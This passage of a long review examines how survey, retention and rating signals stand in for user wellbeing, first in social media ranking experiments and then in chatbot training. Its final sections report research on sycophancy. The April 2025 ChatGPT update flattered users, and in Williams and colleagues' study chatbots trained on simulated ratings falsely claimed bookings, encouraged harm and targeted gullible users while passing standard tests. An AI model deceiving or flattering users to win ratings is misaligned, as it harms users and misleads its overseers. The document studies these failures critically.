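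The October 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* presented the question as a way to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published version still has the subtitle "Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems", but it states that a next-day prediction and a 14-day test do not establish longer-run value to users.

### YouTube and Pinterest

YouTube asks viewers what they thought of particular videos and trains a model on the responses to predict how every viewer would answer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube said in 2019 that it ranked videos by these predictions and by engagement. It has also asked people about a whole visit, for example whether their homepage that day had too many clickbait videos or too few new topics.

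In one experiment, YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, which it labelled "trashy". Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. A two-week test would probably have counted against the change.

Pinterest has promoted the general approach to other companies through a *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals*, which it worked on with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* lists two main sources of such signals, in-app surveys and quality labels, which are usually assigned by hand. According to the guide, ranking purely for engagement can bring up clickbait or even harmful content, as MediaPost reports in *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*.

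Spending 10 minutes a day with inspiring content on Pinterest also protected young people against burnout, stress and feeling disconnected, according to a study by UC Berkeley's Greater Good Science Center that Pinterest describes in *A better internet is possible*. The finding is about a kind of content rather than a way of ranking, and it doesn't show that Pinterest's surveys steer people towards that content.

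Pinterest still treats behaviour as a goal. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system, tested on 24 million users, that aims to raise retention by predicting when people will revisit content. It also mentions past experiments in which making recommendations more varied cut clicks and saves by more than 1%.

### "Bad for the world"

In those company papers, survey answers and app use improved together, but they did not in a 2020 case at Facebook that became public through leaks. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that staff asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad, and then demoted those posts.

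In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved this version. A spokesman said the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

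It's unclear from the summary whether the stronger version was better for users. The survey question asks about the world rather than the user, and people can enjoy a post that they think does harm. Workshop participants had often seen answers differ in this way, for example when people were asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make people angry. Still, fewer visits weren't obviously bad for users, since people who left Facebook altogether that autumn felt slightly better.

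The fall in visits might also have been temporary, since the early effect reversed in Facebook's two-year test of feeds with fewer clickbait penalties. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, told Hendrix (2024) that it is hard to persuade someone to accept worse figures now for a benefit two years away.

### Testing a proxy on past experiments

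A company can't run every test for two years, but it can use past experiments to check whether a quick measure, such as a survey answer, predicts the long-term outcome it cares about. For each experiment, it compares the effect on the quick measure with the effect on the long-term outcome. This is a much better check than comparing users with one another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point on the "likely to return" question goes with an extra point of life satisfaction three months later, on a scale from 0 to 10. The company uses this to predict how four changes to the feed will affect life satisfaction, then measures what happens:

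| Change to the feed | Effect on survey answer | Predicted effect on life satisfaction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More videos ending in cliffhangers | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| More videos like last night's | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| No autoplay after midnight | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| A stopping point after 30 minutes | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.04 |

The prediction always has the wrong sign. The two answers correlate across users because cheerful people answer both questions favourably, but changing the feed doesn't change anyone's temperament. In this example, the feed change raises the survey answer by making the app harder to put down.

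Meta's *Retentive Relevance* reports that users' survey answers about their interests did not help predict who would return the next day. Yet Meta says that ranking Reels by predicted answers to the same question improved retention. A survey question may therefore help a company choose better videos even if the answers don't help it predict which users will return.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) cites the surrogate index of Athey, Chetty and colleagues, a method from economics for estimating long-term effects from short-term measures. Researchers use older data to learn how several short-term measures together predict the long-term outcome. They then calculate the predicted outcome for each person in a new experiment and compare the groups' averages. This works only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through those measures, and if the measures predict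 the outcome as they did in the older data. Both conditions fail in the example, because a higher answer caused by cliffhangers doesn't mean the same as one caused by a cheerful temperament.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, avoid relying on differences between users. They studied 307 A/B tests of a recommender and defined a proxy's quality as

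quality = *r* / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here *r* is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments, and the noise is the variance of the sampling error in the new experiment.

Suppose a careful survey has *r* = 0.8 and three times as much noise as signal, while a click measure has *r* = 0.5 and a quarter as much noise as signal. The survey's quality is 0.40 and the click measure's is 0.45. Ten times as many participants would cut the noise to a tenth, raising the survey's quality to 0.70 and the click measure's to 0.49. A company that runs only small experiments will therefore tend to prefer clicks, even when it knows that surveys are closer to what it wants.

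The true effects are unknown, and the correlation between measured effects can be badly misleading. If one group has more enthusiastic users by chance, both the proxy and the outcome will look better in that group. In a simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects correlate at only 0.2, while the sampling errors correlate at 0.7 and have twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects would correlate at (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.53. The researchers estimate the error from the variation within each experiment and remove it before judging the proxy.

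They tried this on three measures that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. One of them had a quality of just 0.03. The best combination reached 0.30, which under the researchers' assumptions would get the direction of the long-term effect right about 60% of the time. (Many of those effects are close to zero, so getting the direction wrong often costs little.)

Chou examines how a company should make decisions when it can measure the outcome only imprecisely. In a Netflix programme of 15 experiments, clicks were the proxy and plays the outcome. The best decision rule gave 52% of the weight to clicks when each group had 5 million people, but about 90% to plays when each had 25 million. Relying only on the proxy becomes riskier as experiments grow. If a misleading picture slightly raises clicks but not plays, a small experiment will probably miss the rise in clicks, while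 a very large one will detect it, and a rule based only on clicks will then favour the picture.

The same reasoning applies if the slow outcome is wellbeing, and it suggests that a platform's largest experiments should give the most weight to direct measures of how people are doing. But Netflix's outcome was plays, and most of the survey research above uses retention. Even a careful test against retention can't show that a proxy tracks wellbeing.

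### When retention chooses the question

Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley, another organizer of the workshop, defends retention in the interview with Hendrix, arguing that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is a reasonable starting point, but *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points to research in which people return out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives. Many of the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were still using it.

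Surveys can have this problem too, because of how companies choose the questions. A company that kept only questions that predict retention would drop "worth your time" after seeing the results of *Retentive Relevance*. But answers can fail to predict retention either because they are random or because they measure something else. For example, someone might say that a video wasn't worth her time and still come back the next day. Her answer is one of the most informative that a company worried about compulsive use could get, but it makes the question look worse at predicting retention.

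Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to their survey question shared little information with any single engagement signal, so the answers may measure something besides engagement. But the ranking system uses predicted answers, and many of the inputs to those predictions are forecasts of engagement. Any part of an answer that the inputs can't predict has no effect on the ranking. The Reels model has the same limitation.

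Companies also check surveys against behaviour. Li and colleagues treat their survey as valid partly because users who answer "satisfied" tend to behave more favourably towards the video. Yu and colleagues test their predictions against dislikes and reports, since the same user rarely answers about more than one video. These checks are sensible ways to catch a faulty question, but if people regularly watched to the end of videos they regretted, an accurate survey would disagree with watch time, and the company might conclude that the survey was wrong.

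The surveys still have some use. Fewer reports and fewer "not interested" clicks suggest that people saw less of what they disliked, even though visits hardly changed. But when a survey was chosen based on retention and both improve, the survey adds little independent evidence that users benefited.

The published tests of survey-based ranking don't measure wellbeing, but Facebook has sometimes measured it for other changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal 2018 survey of 100,000 people about the "meaningful social interactions" ranking, which news reports on that metric don't mention. The survey found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, though it would miss harm that reached both groups through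 angrier posts by publishers and politicians. Instagram's test of hiding likes reduced reported negative comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. A change can therefore improve answers to a narrow question without detectably improving general wellbeing.

A platform could ask a second survey question and not use the answers in ranking or launch decisions. It could choose the question by checking whether past changes that raised its scores also raised wellbeing. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations on wellbeing takes about 39,000 people per group, so 50 experiments with two groups each would need about 4 million answers. Meta's tests of the Reels model involved more than 10 million users, but only a small share of them would answer a survey.

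## Experiments that changed feeds from outside the platforms

Researchers can study or change a feed without the company's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. This small program can read a web page and move, hide or add posts before the page appears on screen. The researchers can also ask the volunteers any questions they like. The main drawback is that the extension works only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

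### How Twitter's ranked tweets made people feel

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter had ranked for each of 806 American users, covering the screen so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, then showed each person all of the tweets, about 20 in total, in random order. People said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

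| Reaction to ranked tweets, compared with chronological ones | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Felt angry | +0.27 |
| Felt anxious | +0.12 |
| Felt happy | +0.12 |
| Felt sad | +0.09 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Political tweets: felt angry | +0.37 |
| Political tweets: wanted to see tweets like it | −0.18 |
| Political tweets: feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms tend to keep ranking changes that bring users back. Instead, all four emotions rose, which suggests that ranking by engagement favours tweets that provoke a strong reaction of any kind. The SDs here are for reactions to tweets, not overall wellbeing, so the 0.27 SD for anger isn't comparable with the 0.06 SD gain in wellbeing from leaving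 Facebook in 2020.

People wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

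### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a different ranking. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten tweets with the most points. Compared with Twitter's own selection, these tweets made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

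Part of this result follows almost automatically from the survey design, because people reported their feelings and preferences together, and someone who has just been annoyed by a tweet is likely to say they don't want more like it. The simulation also used people's actual answers, which a platform rarely has. Choosing the better half of a set of posts by actual answers raises the average answer by about 0.8 SD. Choosing by predictions that correlate with the answers at 0.2, as Cunningham and colleagues reported for one platform, raises it by only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 SD. A platform can make up some of the difference because it chooses from hundreds of posts instead of 20.

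The simulated feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. It did not significantly change how people felt about either side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell a great deal without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. A platform might also find polite tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Such tweets may have been scarce in this sample, since Twitter had picked about half of it for engagement.

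### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking algorithms on the feeds people actually used. The researchers ran a competition for new algorithms, picked three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension sent the top few dozen posts on Facebook, X and Reddit to the researchers' server, which sent back an altered feed. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay.

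The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. A negative number means less polarization, worse experiences or lower wellbeing.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization | Experiences | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
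| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
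| Add News | Adds posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five pooled | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The wellbeing questions came from the WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days have been full of things that interest them. The pooled estimate is −0.003 SD (standard error 0.019, 95% interval −0.040 to +0.034), so an average gain as large as the one from leaving Facebook is unlikely. Pooling could hide opposite effects from different rankings, but none of the five estimates is far from zero. Each has an interval of about ±0.055 SD, so a single ranking might still help or harm a little.

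The polarization score combined how warmly people felt towards each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends in each party. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party's voters and towards the other party's shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, where the average gap was about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year.

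The evidence for this fall is modest. The interval for the full score runs from −0.051 to −0.003 SD, and the researchers had planned ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and the rankings had no effect, at least one would still show evidence this strong about one time in five.

The evidence that people's experiences got worse is statistically stronger (p below 0.01). For each platform, people said whether in the past two weeks they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may find bad news and contradictory opinions unpleasant, or may have missed posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. A platform that judged the five rankings by polarization alone would choose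 Add News, which did worst on these experiences.

With the five rankings pooled, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking apparently did not keep desktop users there the longest, so a better feed need not always reduce engagement.

### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial involving three of the same researchers. For six weeks, an extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. It scored text with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that predicts what share of human raters would call a piece of text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.33. For half of the treatment group, it also hid posts that scored high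 for "alienation", or language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders. Half of the control group saw everything, and the other half had posts hidden at random.

With the filter, toxic posts and comments made up 0.05% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 7.75% for the control group. But among the 664 people in the main analysis, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD relative to the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.25. Scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21 on the GAD-7, and by 0.9 out of 24 on the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts.

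The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. This figure uses a cut-off of 9 on the PHQ-8, chosen to match 10 on the longer PHQ-9. With a cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-8, the rise is 9 percentage points. Symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher after 12 weeks, though fewer people answered that survey.

The random-hiding group makes it less likely that people were unsettled by losing posts of any kind. Its symptoms were 0.08 SD lower than those of people who saw everything, a difference well within chance (interval −0.24 to +0.08 SD). Random hiding could still have done some harm, but probably no more than about half as much as the toxicity filter appeared to do. The comparison is imperfect because random hiding removed about 6% of posts and comments, while the toxicity filters removed about 8%. A demand effect is also unlikely, because people in the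 treatment group were no more likely than the controls to report a change in their social media experience.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people missed the company of others, because even a hostile argument shows that other people are around and care about the same things. They cite a 0.34 SD rise in loneliness, but this is the weakest of their main results. They added the loneliness questions after seeing that symptoms had risen in the first of two waves of participants, and accidentally left out one of the scale's three items. The estimate comes from only 171 people, all in the second wave. First-wave participants answered the questions only at 12 weeks, when the difference was 0.07 SD and could easily have been due to chance. Combining the waves gives 0.21 SD.

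The differences between users partly fit the theory. Symptoms rose more among people who saw more posts from ordinary accounts, such as their friends', rather than from public figures and pages. The rise was 0.17 SD for Facebook use and 0.21 SD for Twitter use, but only 0.01 SD for Reddit, where people gather more around topics than friends. However, these comparisons are between different kinds of people, and the researchers had not planned the ones about feeds and platforms.

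Politics may also play a part, but losing toxic political posts can't explain much of the effect on Facebook, because only about 9% of toxic posts there were political. Of the political ones in participants' feeds, 48% favoured the participant's own party, 11% favoured the other party and 41% were unclear. That matches the Twitter audit, in which the tweets people preferred were still hostile towards the other side.

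### How far to trust the two trials

The two trials' results seem to conflict. One of the five rankings in the larger trial also reduced toxicity, by moving toxic posts down the feed. The interval for that ranking's estimated effect on wellbeing runs from −0.050 to +0.056 SD, which excludes a harm of 0.15 SD. If the two trials' scales are interchangeable, the results differ by more than chance would usually produce.

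The larger trial was a weak intervention, however. Before the changes began, the median participant with recorded data spent less than three minutes a day on Facebook in the desktop browser, and less than a minute each on X and Reddit. Over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total, so the new rankings probably affected only a small part of what most people saw. People in the toxicity trial said they did about 60% or more of their Facebook, X and Reddit use on a desktop. That trial also removed toxic posts completely instead of moving them further down the feed.

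Most answers in the larger trial came before six months had passed. Three of the rankings reached Facebook only on 21 October, eight days before the pre-election survey opened. That survey drew 5,700 responses, and the final one in January drew 3,739. The trial is good evidence that these rankings, seen mostly on a desktop, had little average effect on wellbeing over a few weeks or months. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed, including on their phones.

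The toxicity trial has the opposite weakness, because its intervention was strong but its sample was small. The researchers hoped to recruit about 2,578 participants but enrolled 1,394 because advertising cost more than expected. Only 699 completed the six-week survey. With a standard error of 0.051 SD, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or more. If the true harm were 0.05 SD, a trial this precise would find a significant result about one time in six, and the significant estimates would average about 0.13 SD.

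The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. If it is right, hiding about one in twelve posts and comments harmed users two and a half times as much as leaving Facebook helped users in 2020. That could happen if people value something in toxic posts and other parts of the feed do more damage, but it would be surprising.

Several other checks support the result. Symptoms rose in both waves, one during an election campaign and one outside it. People in the treatment group were no more likely to drop out. The researchers changed some details of their planned analysis, but following the plan exactly gives almost the same estimate, 0.14 SD. The interval excludes any benefit, so the finding that filtering didn't make people much happier is fairly secure, but the finding that it made them worse off needs replication. A repeat of the same size could detect harm of 0.15 SD, while detecting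 0.05 SD would take about eight times as many people, or roughly 5,400 who complete the survey.

### What a toxicity score leaves out

Classifiers such as Perspective have an obvious appeal as a signal for ranking. They can score every post as soon as it appears, without asking users anything. In the larger trial, the ranking that demoted toxic posts combined Perspective's scores as follows:

score = positive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

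Each term is an average. The positive qualities are reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity includes insults and threats. Here are two posts with invented scores:

| | Positive qualities | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's furious post about her landlord evicting her | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 − 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.15 |
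| A stranger's thank-you to an airline | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The airline post ranks higher, although the reader might have wanted to phone the friend. Perspective scores only the words, which don't show that she is a friend. Even if raters all agreed that her post was rude, they might still be unable to tell whether a particular reader was better off seeing it.

Classifiers can also fail at the narrower task of recognizing a quality in text. In tests, Perspective's nuance classifier could tell a nuanced comment from one that wasn't 88% of the time, but in the trial it mostly measured length, so Stray and colleagues dropped it. They also dropped the scores for profanity and flirtation because these flagged too many constructive comments.

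A platform that ranked posts this way would give creators a reason to write posts that score well with the classifier. Stray and colleagues expect this to help, because politicians and journalists might become more constructive to reach more people. But creators might instead learn to express the same contempt politely. We can't tell from either trial which would happen, because the extensions changed the feeds of a few thousand scattered people, so creators had no reason to adapt.

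Platforms could moderate in ways that reduce the possible downside for readers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a click-through warning over toxic posts, letting people set their own threshold, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from public figures. They do not want platforms to stop moderating. Their trial measured only the people whose feeds they filtered, not the people whom toxic posts attack, and they cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline. A platform might reasonably accept a small downside for readers to protect others, but it should then justify its filter by the harm it prevents to those people and not assume that readers feel better too.

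## User ratings and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

The browser extensions in those trials could only move, hide or add posts that other people had written, but a chatbot's developer can train it to write whatever people rate highly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

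### From ratings to replies

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good replies. They then collect judgements, either from paid raters who compare replies to the same message or from users who click a thumb. With these they train a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score, *r*. A common version for paired comparisons sets the scores so that

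chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance. In the last step the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers also limit how far the chatbot can drift from its earlier behaviour. In an idealized form,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β)

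where a smaller β allows more drift. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 20% of its replies, and people prefer the flattering reply 55% of the time. The flattering reply then scores 0.2 points higher. With β = 1, training raises the share of flattering replies only to 23%. With β = 0.1 it reaches 65%, and with β = 0.05 it reaches 93%. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot.

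*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this idealized case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It concludes that sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, comes from people's preferences and not from mistakes in the reward model, so predicting the ratings more accurately would not remove it.

A recommender also favours items with high predicted scores, but it can choose only among posts that exist. A chatbot can gradually learn to write the reply that best exploits an error in the score. It also combines two of the ways a proxy gets gamed, because it is both the system that the developer optimizes and the creator of the content. It writes for one reader, using what she has just told it, and she may also be the person who rates the reply.

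### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in the weight given to thumbs ratings could be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins by 0.71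 to 0.69 if thumbs make up 30% of the total, but loses by 0.72 to 0.68 if they make up 40%.

OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and says only that thumbs ratings probably amplified the flattery. Neither of its accounts includes a test of the model retrained without the thumbs signal, so the evidence that the ratings caused the flattery is weaker than retellings often suggest.

The update had passed most of its checks. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, so this test partly measured the same signal OpenAI had just used in training. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it.

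Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, a decision it later called wrong. It says the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Employees gave a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel about sycophancy. Four said users in the tests were more likely to come back daily, so retention was also a misleading signal.

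By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. In its second account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good.

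That last change matters more than the promise about satisfaction because it lets someone overrule a favourable number. Long-term satisfaction is still a rating, and users can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Flattering only the people it works on

Months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot could learn from thumbs ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that initially behaved well, in repeated rounds on ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users asked for help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and political questions.

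Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted to take drugs or steal, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When its booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that it had booked their trip, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad news low ratings.

At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the personal-problems test so that only 2% did, and the rest preferred good advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. This still worked when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. Invented approval rates for 100 users show why training favours this:

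| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from 98 ordinary users | Approval from 2 manipulable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 20% | 69.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
| Flatters only the two | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

A developer watching the average would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity might not reveal the problem either, because the chatbot misbehaves only in response to certain cues. When 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on these tests.

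The remedies only partly worked. Adding examples from safety training did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, so developers can't rely on a chatbot's stated reasoning to judge whether it is serving someone's wellbeing.

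Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so their results show what training on such ratings can do, not how often real users give them. The models were also small by current standards. The comparison with paid raters probably still holds, because a chatbot often has a good deal of information about its user and can learn tricks that work on particular users. It usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

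### Higher ratings and fewer apologies

Real people also rate flattery highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 chatbot models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

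The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The last column gives the effects in standard deviations, estimated from the published confidence intervals assuming groups of equal size.

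| Outcome | Effect of the flattering chatbot (points) | Approximate effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +1.03 | +0.6 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.3 |
| Rated the replies as good | +0.46 | +0.3 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.61 | +0.3 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of participants admitted fault or apologized after using the disapproving version, compared with 50% after using the flattering one. People often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Telling them a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive.

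These results show that a rating can rise while the advice gets worse, but they don't show how much less willing to apologize an ordinary chatbot makes people. One version took the user's side and the other took the opposite side. There was no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people softening after criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The other two experiments largely avoid this problem because participants imagined themselves in disputes that Reddit readers had already judged. In those experiments, flattery had larger effects on both feeling in the right and willingness to make amends. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, not what happened to the friendships or how people felt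 later.

### Thumbs ratings on Claude

Anthropic has compared thumbs ratings with signs of harm in real conversations with its chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might disempower users by leaving them with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't their own, or by leading them to act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that the government is following them, pronouncing a partner "toxic", and scripting a break-up message word for word. A language model classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

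Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300. The figure was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms of each type appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

The researchers also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Some contained signs that the user had gone on to act:

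| Type of distortion | Ratings when there was potential for harm | Ratings when the user appeared to have acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings don't show people changing their minds. The right-hand column covers conversations in which someone came back and wrote, for example, that she had sent the message and regretted it instantly. Regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for, so the low ratings in those conversations partly reflect how they were selected. People who sent the message and were happy with it, or who never mentioned it again, would be missing. The figure for value judgements may also be based on few cases, since the much larger December sample contained no detected example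 of someone acting on one.

The first row of the table shows that people who adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation well, presumably because they still believed it. A later rating can correct an earlier one only if the person has since found out that something went wrong.

Higher ratings don't prove that users prefer being disempowered, either. Someone who wants a message written and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, and the ratings don't show what she would have thought of a reply that asked what she wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, and let the reward model choose. Letting it choose from more replies didn't much change how often it picked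 a disempowering one, so it didn't share the bias in the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but it didn't protect users from such replies either.

### Asking later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested ratings that people give after they learn how things turned out. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using another AI model in place of human raters. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. The simulation might be wrong, but its outcome didn't depend on how well the chatbot had promoted the product, so overselling no longer led to better ratings.

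Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions. They rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether they had bought the right thing.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

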